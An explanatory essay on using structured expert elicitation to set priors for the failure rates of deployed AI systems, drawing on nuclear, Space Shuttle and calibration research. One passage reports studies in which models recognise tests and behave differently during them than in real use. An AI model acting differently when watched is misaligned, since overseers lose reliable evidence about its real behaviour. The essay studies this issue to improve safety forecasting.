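# Structured expert elicitation of failure-rate priors for deployed AI systems

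## Why experts are asked how often a tested AI system will fail in use

Structured expert elicitation turns what several specialists know about an unmeasured quantity into a probability distribution. Risk analysts use it when a decision has to be made before the data are available. An AI developer knows how often a system failed in tests, but has to decide whether to release it, and with what safeguards, before knowing how often it will fail in use.

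The problem is older than AI. In *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, a review of how engineers judge equipment that is still in design, Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006) observe that nobody can properly assess a system's reliability until it is in use. They write equipment's failure rate as λ(e), where e stands for its design, its construction, its environment and the way people use it, so the rate changes when e does. Releasing an AI model from the laboratory to the public changes both its environment and the way people use it.

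A *failure rate* is the number of failures of a defined kind per unit of use. If a chatbot falsely claims to have searched the web in 8 of 200,000 test replies, its failure rate in the test is 4 per 100,000 replies. A *prior* is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, stated before seeing the data that will update it. Before the chatbot's release, an expert might put a 70% chance on its failure rate in use being below 12 per 100,000 replies and spread the other 30% over higher values.

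Experts usually express such a distribution through *quantiles*. A quantile is a value that the unknown quantity falls below with a stated probability, so an expert whose 95% quantile is 32 per 100,000 sees a 5% chance of a higher rate. The 5% and 95% quantiles are the ends of a 90% interval. *Coverage* is the share of an expert's intervals that contain the true value, so it is 70% if 14 out of 20 do. If the expert had given those as 90% intervals, this would show *overconfidence*, which means that the intervals contain the true value less often than the expert said they would. Overconfidence is common. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, mentions studies in which 95% intervals contained as few as 65% of the true values.

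### Why the test rate and the deployed rate differ

Much of the gap between failure rates in tests and in use comes from the choice of prompts. Developers make many safety tests hard on purpose, since a test that every model passes can no longer show progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports results on conversations that earlier models had not handled well and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

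It matters whether a failure rate comes from representative or adversarial prompts, because the two rates can differ by a factor of thousands. Representative prompts are a fair sample of what users send. Adversarial prompts come from red-teaming, in which people or other AI models try to make the system fail. Suppose red-teamers get the chatbot to invent a search in 30 of 100 attempts, or 30,000 per 100,000, while in ordinary use it does so 6 times per 100,000. Both figures are sound, but the red-team figure measures how well the chatbot withstands attacks and is useless for forecasting how many users will encounter the failure.

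Failure rates from adversarial tests also transfer poorly between models. OpenAI expected its older models to do worse than Astra on a set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals) because attackers had designed those prompts against earlier models. The company ran these tests on the model alone, without the finished product's classifiers and other safeguards.

After launch, a model is also used by different people, with different instructions and tools, than in testing, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's testing methods, points out. Even a fair sample of last month's conversations becomes outdated because what people ask changes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists new applications, world events, third-party tools and the seasons among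 the causes.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Tests are often easy to tell from real use. When Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had a model sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests and about 5% of those from real use. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks such awareness in its own models could make behavioural tests weaker evidence about the real world.

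Models that recognize a test may behave better in it than in use, or worse, and neither the direction nor the size of the effect is known. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models that compared a test of whether they heed warnings with roughly matching cases from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The purpose the models assumed the test had seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed its purpose correctly, compared with 23% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions.

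Finally, graders miss some failures. A grader is the person or, more often, the AI model that labels each reply as a failure or not. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the counts from its own monitor for cheating as lower bounds for this reason. If a grader catches 80% of failures both before and after release, the ratio of the two measured rates is still correct, but the true rate in use is a quarter higher than the measured one. If it catches 80% in tests but only 50% in real use, where conversations are messier, the measured ratio of the rate in use to the rate in tests will also be too low.

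### The deployment ratio

One number can carry all of these differences. The *deployment ratio* is the failure rate in deployment divided by the failure rate measured in pre-release tests, which gives

deployed rate = test rate × deployment ratio.

The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because it separates what the developer has measured from what somebody still has to judge. If the chatbot's test rate is 4 per 100,000 and the ratio turns out to be 2, users will encounter 8 failures per 100,000 replies. For the red-team rate in the example above, the ratio would be 1/5,000. The ratio is therefore specific to the test and the kind of failure, and an expert who does not know how the testers chose their prompts has no basis for judging it.

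If the test finds no failures, the ratio can't be calculated because its denominator is zero. Williams and colleagues avoid this by estimating every rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N the number of replies. Zero failures in 200,000 replies then count as a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. With counts this small, the ratio reflects a good deal of chance in the test as well as real differences between test and use.

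More tests of the same kind give a more precise test failure rate, but they don't reduce uncertainty about the ratio of the deployment failure rate to the test failure rate, because the deployment rate can't be measured until after release. A better approach is to make the test resemble deployment so closely that the ratio must be near 1. Williams and colleagues attempt this by taking conversations from an earlier model's deployment and having the new model write the next response. This helps a great deal, though at least one of their forecasts missed badly.

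Simulating deployment can also miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments could not measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the test queries most likely to elicit a behaviour to the far larger number of queries in deployment. But the paper acknowledges that this method also relies on past queries being representative of future ones.

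Some questions remain that cannot be answered from test counts. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the relevance of its own red-team findings to deployment depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would act there as it did in the audit. Published test results may give little help with the second question. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 documents the model's awareness of tests but offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changes its behaviour.

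A developer with several past releases can and should compute the ratio for each. Experts must still judge whether the last model's ratio applies to a new model with new tools. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, insist that expert judgment should be used only where data are insufficient or inappropriate and there is little opportunity to collect more.

### Why a best guess will not do

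Suppose two experts both think the chatbot's ratio is most likely about 2. Ana's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 0.5, 2 and 8, and Ben's are 1.3, 2 and 3. The company would delay release if it expected more than 20 failures per 100,000 replies, which means a ratio above 5 if the test rate is 4 per 100,000. If each expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Ana thinks a ratio above 5 has about a 14% chance, and Ben thinks it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the company had asked only for best guesses, both experts would have answered 2, and their agreement would have reassured it.

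Ana's middle value also understates the average deployed rate. It implies 8 per 100,000, but the mean is about 11 because her distribution has a long upper tail. Hanea and colleagues discuss the shortcut of collecting point estimates and using the spread between experts to measure uncertainty. They recommend asking each expert for a distribution instead. With Ana and Ben, the shortcut would show no uncertainty because their best guesses are the same.

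An analyst can also update a distribution with data collected after release. Suppose the prior for the deployed rate is a gamma distribution, a standard choice for rates, and counts as much as observing 2 failures in 20,000 replies. Its mean is 10 per 100,000, and its 90% interval runs from about 2 to 24. If the first 300,000 replies after release contain 12 failures, the analyst adds the counts to get 14 failures in 320,000 replies, which gives a mean of 4.4 per 100,000 and a 90% interval from 2.6 to 6.5. If the analyst had looked after only 10,000 replies and found no failures, the estimate would have dropped to 6.7 per 100,000 rather than zero. This arithmetic assumes that failures occur independently and at a steady rate, which is optimistic. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next.

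### What makes an elicitation structured

Hanea and colleagues call expert elicitation "structured" only if it uses more than one expert, avoids free-for-all discussion and asks questions that data could in principle settle. They class other elicitation as unscientific.

The first step is to write a precise question. "How reliable will the chatbot be?" is too vague to answer. A better question is "In its first 30 days on the public product, with web search switched on, in how many of every 100,000 replies will this grader find a claimed search that did not happen?", because the company will know the answer a month after launch. The conditions should also be fixed because, as Bedford and colleagues argue, a failure rate depends partly on choices that a designer or user has yet to make, and it does not always make sense to put a probability on such choices. It is better to ask separately about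 the chatbot with search and without it.

Experts then write down their first judgments in private to limit anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. O'Hagan, a statistician, tested this on people attending his courses, about 90 for each version of the exercise. He asked for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. A senior engineer who opens the meeting by suggesting about double the test rate anchors everyone else in the same way.

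Experts express the uncertainty in their private judgments, usually as quantiles. The organisers choose how to combine the answers before they see any, so that they can't pick a method because it gives a convenient result. Someone also records the question, the evidence, the judgments and the reasons in writing, so that an outsider can decide whether to adopt the final distribution.

On how to combine the answers, practitioners divide. One school uses a formula. The commonest is the *linear pool*, a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions:

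p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … , with weights that add up to 1.

The pooled chance of a ratio above 5 is about 7% if Ana and Ben have equal weights, and about 11% if Ana's weight is 0.8. Theory does not settle which pooling rule to use. O'Hagan cites a result that no fixed rule can satisfy two reasonable-sounding consistency requirements at once.

In the other approach, the experts talk until they agree on one distribution. Unlike averaging, discussion lets experts share information that others lack. Ben may not know that the new release adds a search tool, and once Ana tells him, he can no longer justify his narrow interval. But juniors defer to seniors, loud people crowd out quiet ones, and the wish to agree can produce an overconfident consensus. O'Hagan, who helped develop one of the discussion-based methods, concedes that it is unclear whose belief the result represents. The agreed distribution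 may be more a compromise than a consensus, though averaging has a similar problem, since a pooled distribution is no individual's belief.

Three protocols dominate the field, with more than a hundred commissioned applications between them. In Cooke's classical model, experts work separately and answer some questions whose true answers the analyst knows. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions, weighting each expert by their score on those questions. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts judge privately, discuss their differences with a trained facilitator, and then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing them. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts judge privately, discuss, and judge privately again, and the analyst combines the second judgments with a formula.

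Hanea and colleagues know of no adequately powered experiment that compares the three methods, so people must choose among them based more on reasoning and track records than on trials. There is even less evidence for AI. Researchers have used IDEA and related methods to ask experts about AI risk, but no published study appears to have used any of the three to elicit the failure rate of a deployed model, so anyone who does this is borrowing a method from other fields.

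## Failure probabilities that experts judged before the record came in

For more than half a century, engineers have judged failure rates before the data came in, and some of those rates are now known. Nuclear power has a long and well-documented record of such judgments. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, estimated the risk of accidents at 100 American reactors. Its analysts had little usable operating history, so they judged how often pumps, valves and generators would fail, then combined those rates in *fault trees*, diagrams that trace an accident back to the smaller failures that could cause it.

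### Reactor parts

Bedford and Cooke (2012), in *Expert opinion*, class the Reactor Safety Study's data as an unstructured survey of expert opinion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains the procedure. For each kind of part, the analysts collected failure rates from the armed forces, NASA, general industry and operating reactors. They plotted the values, decided how much weight to give each one, and chose a range that covered about 90% of the points. They rounded each end of the range to 1 or 3 times a power of ten, because the sources often disagreed by a factor of ten or more.

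The analysts then turned each range into a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Two numbers fix such a curve. If L and U are the 5% and 95% quantiles,

median = √(L × U), σ = ln(U/L) / 3.29, mean = median × exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5% and 95% points of a bell curve. For an emergency diesel generator's failure to start, the range was 0.01 to 0.1 per attempt. The median is therefore 0.032, σ is 0.70 and the mean is 0.040, or one failure in 25 attempts.

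The analysts adjusted the figures from their sources when they set the ranges. For a diesel that had started and was running under emergency load, the industrial figures lay between 0.0001 and 0.001 failures per hour, and the study's range was 0.0003 to 0.03. This allowed for emergency diesels at reactors to fail at up to 30 times the highest industrial rate. An expert who judges a deployment ratio makes the same kind of allowance.

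The study treated these distributions mainly as descriptions of variation from plant to plant, though it accepted that they could also serve as Bayesian priors. The difference matters to anyone who runs a single plant, because its diesels may consistently be among the worst in the country. In *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980) used the general distribution as a prior and updated it with the plant's own records. If one plant's diesels failed in 10 of 100 attempts to start, their expected failure rate would rise from 0.04 to about 0.08.

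The analysts checked the study's ranges against 17 reactors that had operated throughout 1972. Utilities reported about 700 failures and anomalies for that year. The analysts cut these to 303 by leaving out plants that had run for only part of the year and failures that did not concern safety. They calculated each rate by dividing the number of failures by plants × parts per plant × hours. For example, if each of the 17 plants had 20 pumps and nine pumps in total failed during the year's 8,760 hours, the rate would be about 3 failures per million pump-hours.

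The observed rates did not contradict the ranges, but this was a weak test. Where the analysts had reactor experience, they had used it as their main basis for setting the ranges, so the ranges were likely to cover the observed rates.

A review committee under Harold Lewis claimed in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its error bounds, which made its ranges too narrow. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, replied that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily greatly, according to *WASH-1400* (1981), an article comparing the study's predictions with operating experience.

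Later analysts widened such ranges by assigning their endpoints to less extreme quantiles. One version treats the endpoints of a published 5% to 95% range as the 20% and 80% quantiles. For the diesel that fails to start, σ then rises from 0.70 to 1.37, and the new 90% interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.3. The median stays the same, but the mean doubles to 0.08, so the operator should expect twice as many failures.

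Relabelling also assumes that experts are overconfident by the same amount every time. The psychologist Jon Baron, whose reply appears in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently. He sees overconfidence as a psychological problem and thinks that asking people differently might help a lot.

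Repair times, which analysts had also estimated for reactor risk studies, provided a better test. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, describe a 1987 study in which Mosleh and colleagues compared such estimates with plants' maintenance records. The estimated average was within a factor of four of the recorded one in 11 of 12 cases, and it was too high in 9 of 12, which is cautious for a safety study. The experts did worse on spread, systematically underestimating how much average repair times differed from one plant or component to another.

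This suggests caution in applying estimates from one AI product to another. An expert may judge the average deployment ratio of past releases well but badly misjudge how far the next release could depart from it.

Core melts, unlike failures of single components, are too rare for their frequency to be estimated by counting. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) instead began with a distribution based on operating experience, including near misses. They then treated the Reactor Safety Study's estimate as one expert's opinion and used Bayes' theorem to update the distribution with it. The size of the update depended on a model of the study's credibility, which took the critics' view into account.

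This is a sensible way to use a number that somebody else has elicited, since it takes the number into account without fully accepting it, but somebody still has to judge its credibility. Pickard, Lowe and Garrick's *Methods for the elicitation and use of expert opinion in risk assessment*, a review of five areas of nuclear practice that included component failure rates, found evidence that expert opinion can work well in practical settings. It also found that most applications relied on the experts' common sense, with little help from anyone trained in probability. In the American regulator's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, Xing and Morrow (2024) still recommend expert judgment for issues where data are sparse or do not apply.

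### The Space Shuttle

Estimating failure rates for the Space Shuttle required experts to tell a rare failure from a very rare one, not just to get the middle and the spread roughly right, as with repair times. After the Challenger accident of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating it, reported that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lowest.

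The fleet flew 135 missions and lost two vehicles, Challenger and Columbia, a loss rate of 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been right.

That comparison favors the engineers a little, because Feynman published their figures after the first loss. A fairer test leaves out Challenger and the 24 flights before it, which leaves 110 flights and one loss. The chance of at least one loss in those flights is about 1 in 900 using the managers' figure and 67% using the engineers'. NASA also changed the vehicle after 1986, which should, if anything, have brought the loss rate closer to the managers' figure.

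One loss in 110 flights practically rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't establish that 1 in 100 was correct, since 1 in 50 or 1 in 300 would fit nearly as well. To support the 1 in 100,000 figure with flight data alone, NASA would have needed a safe launch every day for centuries. Averaging the two groups' probabilities would have given about 1 in 200, which is tolerable, while averaging them on a logarithmic scale would have given 1 in 3,000. When experts disagree by a factor of a thousand, the choice of averaging rule affects the result more than most of their individual judgments do.

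### How far off the estimates are

The Shuttle is a single, famous case. Mosleh and Feldman (2016), in *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability*, assembled a much larger set of expert estimates with known true values. The set included 529 estimates of probabilities or frequencies and 6,106 of physical quantities, such as the size of volcanic fragments. For each one, they divided the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a result of 10 means the expert was wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They weighted the results so that no single topic dominated.

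Failure rates are probabilities, which the experts estimated less accurately than physical quantities. Nearly half of the probability estimates were wrong by a factor of two or more, about 20% by a factor of ten or more, and 2% by a factor of a thousand or more. For physical quantities, the shares were 31%, 8% and 1%.

Mosleh and Feldman used these errors to calculate how wide an interval around a single stated probability should be to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. It should run from 0.02 to 36 times the estimate. If an expert says that a chatbot will fail 8 times in 100,000 replies, the interval runs from 0.16 to about 290 failures per 100,000. That is too wide to be useful to most developers, but it is a fair starting point when the expert has no track record and gives no explanation.

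The errors were largest where the true probability was smallest. When that probability was around 1 in 100,000, the expert had about a 90% chance of being wrong by a factor of two and nearly a 60% chance of being wrong by a factor of ten. Most of these errors were overestimates. When the true probability was around 1 in 10, the chance of a factor-of-two error fell to 60%, and large underestimates became more common than large overestimates.

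Mosleh and Feldman sorted the cases by the true probability, and an extremely rare event leaves much more room for guesses that are too high than too low. Their results therefore don't show that experts who state tiny probabilities are usually too pessimistic. A developer has only the estimate and doesn't know the true value. The Shuttle managers stated a tiny probability, and it was too low. The data on very small probabilities were also sparse, and half of the true probabilities in the set were above about 0.1.

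Even without data on past judgments, there is reason to expect experts to judge very small failure probabilities poorly. In the survey *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini (1996), a researcher in computer dependability, asks how anyone could become an expert at such judgments. Learning requires many similar problems, their correct answers, and evidence that bears on those answers. An engineer who says that software will fail less than once in a billion hours has never watched comparable products long enough to check such a claim.

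Strigini concludes that it is more reasonable to trust an engineer who says a product will miss an extreme reliability target than one who says it will meet it, because the first may well have seen projects fail this way. The same holds for an AI developer's staff. Some of them have seen a release misbehave more than expected from testing, but nobody has seen enough releases to recognise one that will fail once in a hundred million conversations.

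Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, argue for a similar limit on expert judgment, but on different grounds. They identify three advantages a risk expert could have: private information, causal understanding, and general forecasting skill. All three are weakest where there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causes well. They conclude that expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing, but only on local, well-understood causal mechanisms. An engineer who built a search tool can probably judge how often it will time out, but has much less claim to authority on how often the whole product will harm someone.

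### Intervals that miss too often

An expert who cannot name the right number could still give an interval wide enough to contain it, but people have done this poorly in laboratory studies. Winkler and colleagues collected studies that counted how often the truth fell outside people's intervals, and some of the results are below.

| Who gave the intervals | Number of judgments | Misses if well calibrated | Actual misses |
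|---|---|---|---|
| Business students, 98% intervals | 880 | 2% | 46% |
| Business students, 99.8% intervals | 500 | 0.2% | 40% |
| Space-systems experts, 90% intervals | 80 | 10% | 44% |
| Atmospheric dispersion experts, 90% intervals | 396 | 10% | 37% |
| Weather forecasters (1971), 98% intervals | 1,269 | 2% | 30% |
| Weather forecasters (1977), 75% intervals | 432 | 25% | 21% |

The space-systems result is the closest to the problem of AI failure rates. Ten experts each judged eight quantities concerning the reliability of space systems and similar equipment. The analyst, Roger Cooke, chose quantities for which the experts would not have access to the answers. The true value fell outside 35 of the 80 intervals, despite the experts' knowledge of the subject.

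Physicists also misjudge the uncertainty in their own measurements. Winkler and colleagues report a study that compared published error ranges for quantities such as the speed of light with the values accepted later. The researchers converted the ranges into 98% intervals, assuming a bell curve, and found that between 0% and 29% of the accepted values fell outside them, depending on the set of measurements.

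But O'Hagan suggests in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that the questions may have been unfair. Many studies ask about facts from reference books, such as the length of a river or the height of a building. Researchers may unconsciously pick interesting facts, which are often interesting because their values are unexpected. People with sensible intervals would then miss more often than they should, and the researchers would call them overconfident.

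This is a good objection, and the weather forecasters of 1977 fit it well. They had to forecast the temperature every day, whether or not the weather was interesting, and their intervals missed slightly less often than they should have. But they also learned the answer the next day, so practice with feedback explains the result just as well as O'Hagan's objection does.

Unusual questions probably inflate the laboratory figures, but a good deal of overconfidence would remain without them. For the business students' 98% intervals to be well calibrated, the researchers would have had to pick surprising answers 23 times as often as chance would. For the space-systems experts the factor is 4.4, which is easier to believe but still large. Nobody picked the maintenance records for their surprise value.

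Feedback reduces overconfidence but does not remove it. After three further groups of business students learned how they had done on their first ten questions, the share of true values outside their extreme bounds fell from 34% to 19%. In another study, extensive feedback reduced the share of true values outside 98% intervals from 50% to 6%. AI developers could give their own experts this kind of practice, since each release gives them new predictions to make and check against results.

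### What people mean by 95%

Students who gave 99.8% intervals missed the true value nearly as often as those who gave 98% intervals, though they should have missed it only a tenth as often. The students seem to have responded to the request for a very safe range and paid little attention to the exact percentage.

O'Hagan tested this idea on people attending one of his courses. He asked them to imagine driving a taxi from Great Missenden, a town northwest of London, to Heathrow Airport, with a passenger who had to arrive by 17:45 on a Friday. The trip is 22 miles and takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. Each person gave two upper limits for the journey time, one they were 95% confident of staying below and one they were "almost sure" of staying below. Half the group answered the 95% question first, without seeing the other.

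The first limit averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. Those who had started with 95% then raised it to get a limit they were almost sure of, and those who had started with "almost sure" lowered it to get a 95% limit. So people distinguished between the two limits only once they had one to compare with the other. O'Hagan says this was a single small sample, which he hoped to repeat.

If an expert's first number means only "very likely", an analyst who enters it into a formula as a 95% quantile adds precision that the expert didn't supply. In the diesel example, treating the same two bounds as 20% and 80% quantiles instead of 5% and 95% quantiles changed the expected failure rate by a factor of two.

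Other experiments also suggest that people's overconfidence depends partly on how the question is asked. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes work by Teigen and Jørgensen, who asked people for intervals that would contain the truth with, say, 90% confidence. When they then asked the same people how often those intervals would be right, the answer was much lower, such as 50%. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite a study in which 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave a whole interval at once, and 57% when they gave each end as a separate judgment. Both figures fall short of 80%, but asking for each end separately removed nearly half of the shortfall.

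After an expert has given a 90% interval for a deployment ratio, the analyst can ask how many of ten such intervals the expert would actually expect to contain the true value. If the expert says six, the analyst should treat the interval as a 60% interval.

The best order for the questions is less settled. Winkler and colleagues recommend asking about the extremes first, so that people do not anchor on a central value. Yet in one of the experiments they review, people were better calibrated when they gave the central quantiles first. Until somebody resolves this, organisers should at least use the same order for every expert and record it.

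### Failures missing from the list

Wide intervals help only with failures that somebody has thought of. In a 1978 study described by O'Hagan, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. One group divided the probability among seven categories, the last being "all other problems". Another group saw only the first three and "all other problems", which now also had to cover the three removed categories.

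People moved only some of the missing probability into the last category, "other problems", and gave the rest to the three causes still on the page. The share for other problems roughly doubled, but it would have grown about sixfold if they had noticed that branches were missing. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the omission.

O'Hagan found a similar effect with numbers, again in a small sample. He asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics and had them spread their probability over ranges. When the lowest range was "less than 60", it received 0.077 on average. When he split it into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", the two together received 0.104. People tend to give every line on a form a reasonable share, so splitting a cause over several lines raises its probability, and leaving it off the form lowers it.

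A risk estimate can depend heavily on the analysts' choice of fault tree and data. In a European exercise that Winkler and colleagues describe, eight teams of nuclear analysts estimated the chance that a reactor's backup water supply would fail. At first, the highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. The ratio rose to 36 after the teams compared their qualitative analyses but kept their own fault trees. It fell to 9 when they used a common fault tree with different data, and was close to 1 when they also used common data.

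So the teams disagreed more over what could go wrong than over how often each thing did. Nobody knew the true failure rate, so their final agreement doesn't establish that they were right. If the common tree had left out an important branch, all eight teams would have missed it.

It is also harder to check that a list is complete than to check one entry on it. Strigini notes that experts are fairly good at finding a visible flaw, because they recognise it from earlier work. To judge whether a fault tree is complete, they must notice what is missing, and they can do that only if they have learned what typical omissions look like. Pump designers have decades of omissions to learn from. When an AI model has a new tool or a new kind of user, last year's list of failures gives experts little to learn from and may mislead them.

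### Forecasts about AI that have resolved

There is little evidence of how well experts forecast AI itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also note that rewording a question without changing the definition can shift by 10 to 15 years experts' forecasts of when AI will match humans.

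The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has some of the few results. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, it asked subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier contests, about near-term events as well as distant catastrophes. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

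One such miss proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times. But biosecurity experts erred in the same direction in the institute's later work on biological risk. Most expected that an AI model would not match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but tests showed that one had done so by April 2025. Both groups of forecasters underestimated how fast AI was improving, and experts who judge a new model's failure rate from their memory of older models could make the same mistake. Greater ability could raise or lower that rate, since a more capable model makes fewer slips but people also give it harder and riskier work.

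The same study's forecasts of harm are much harder to check than these forecasts of what AI can do. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached the virologists' level. A year without such an epidemic would be 99.7% likely under the first estimate and 98.5% likely under the second, so it would provide little evidence for one over the other. Failure rates in a chatbot's ordinary replies are far better suited to calibration, because a popular product generates enough replies to measure them within days.

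Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on the answer format. In surveys of the public connected with the tournament, people who answered in percentages put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at a few percent. People who answered with odds of "1 in" some number, and who saw examples of other rare events, typically gave less than one in a million. On a percentage scale, 1% feels like the lowest possible answer. The odds format makes smaller answers easier to give, but the examples may also have lowered the estimates. No outcome is available to determine which answers were better, but if people have a definite belief about this risk, at least one of the two formats badly misrepresents it.

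An older experiment used ordinary factual questions with known answers. Winkler and colleagues report that when people stated quantiles, the truth fell outside their 98% intervals 34% of the time. When the researchers instead named values and asked for the probability or the odds of exceeding them, this share fell to 5%. Part of the improvement may have come from the choice of values, because people could have inferred from them where the truth was likely to lie. An organiser who asks whether a failure rate will exceed 20 per 100,000 gives experts the same sort of hint.

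For a deployed AI system, the natural format for a failure probability is a count out of a stated number of replies, because the observed failures will eventually be reported that way. Asking the expert again in another format takes a minute. An expert who says "0.1%" and then "1 in 50,000" for the same event has given two estimates that differ by a factor of 50, and the analyst should find that out before release.

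### Three faults with different cures

The errors in these cases have at least three sources, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For example, an expert might estimate that a chatbot will falsely claim to have searched the web 8 times in 100,000 replies, with a 90% interval from 4 to 16.

If the interval is simply too narrow, the analyst can widen it. Treating it as a 60% interval gives a new 90% interval from about 2 to 31. Past intervals show whether this is needed, if there are enough of them and they concern similar questions.

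Suppose instead that the expert considered replies in which the model never calls the search tool, but forgot those in which the tool breaks and the model invents the results. If broken searches add 10 failures per 100,000, the middle estimate should rise from 8 to 18 and the lower bound from 4 to 14. Widening the interval would have moved the lower bound down to 2 when it should have gone up. Because an omitted cause can only add failures, the analyst needs a longer list of causes, drawn up by people who did not write the first one.

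A probability can also be too small to judge directly. Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. They may do better estimating the probability of each step that leads to the failure. If 1 reply in 20 needs a search, 1 search in 500 breaks, and the model hides 1 broken search in 1,000, then 1 reply in 10 million hides a broken search. The developer can measure the first two numbers and test the third by breaking the search tool on purpose.

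That calculation covers only one route to the failure, however, and a product of three measured numbers makes the other routes easy to forget. The analyst should therefore add a separate allowance for causes that nobody has listed. The best guide to its size is how many of the failures that users ran into in past releases were of a kind nobody had listed beforehand.

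## Cooke's classical model and its record in 33 studies

Some experts are much more overconfident than others. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft in the late 1980s, accounts for this by giving more weight to experts who score better on questions with known answers. Analysts have since used it to study volcanoes, food poisoning, reactor accidents and melting ice sheets, and have published enough of their data for others to check whether the weighting helps.

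### Calibration questions

In a *calibration question*, experts estimate a number from their field that they do not know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. In a *target question*, they estimate a number that nobody knows, which is why the study is needed. They answer both in the same form, usually with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of the harm ship-borne invasive species did to the American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about figures the government had not yet published, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats landed in 2006. The 41 target questions concerned the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been if ships had never brought the species in.

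Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer calibration questions that ask for predictions in the experts' exact subject, because nobody can have seen the answers. Past figures from the same subject or predictions in a neighbouring one are acceptable, and past figures from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. General-knowledge questions are no use because experts do no better on them than other people, and Colson and Cooke report that an expert's score on them does not predict performance on questions from the expert's own field. For a chatbot, the obvious calibration questions are the failure rates of earlier releases.

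### Scoring one expert

Three quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into those intervals in the shares

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Suppose that Ana, who gave the wide range for the deployment ratio, answers ten calibration questions. No true value falls below her 5% quantile, four fall between her 5% and 50% quantiles, five between her 50% and 95% quantiles, and one above her 95% quantile. The observed shares are s = (0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The analyst measures how far s is from p with the statistic

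T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

where N is the number of questions and an empty interval adds zero. For Ana,

T = 20 × (0 − 0.047 + 0.053 + 0.069) = 1.50.

If a perfectly calibrated expert answers many independent questions, T follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The probability that T is at least 1.50, Ana's value, is 0.68. This p-value is her *statistical accuracy*. It means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as Ana about two times in three by chance. A score near zero means that a perfectly calibrated expert would rarely do that badly.

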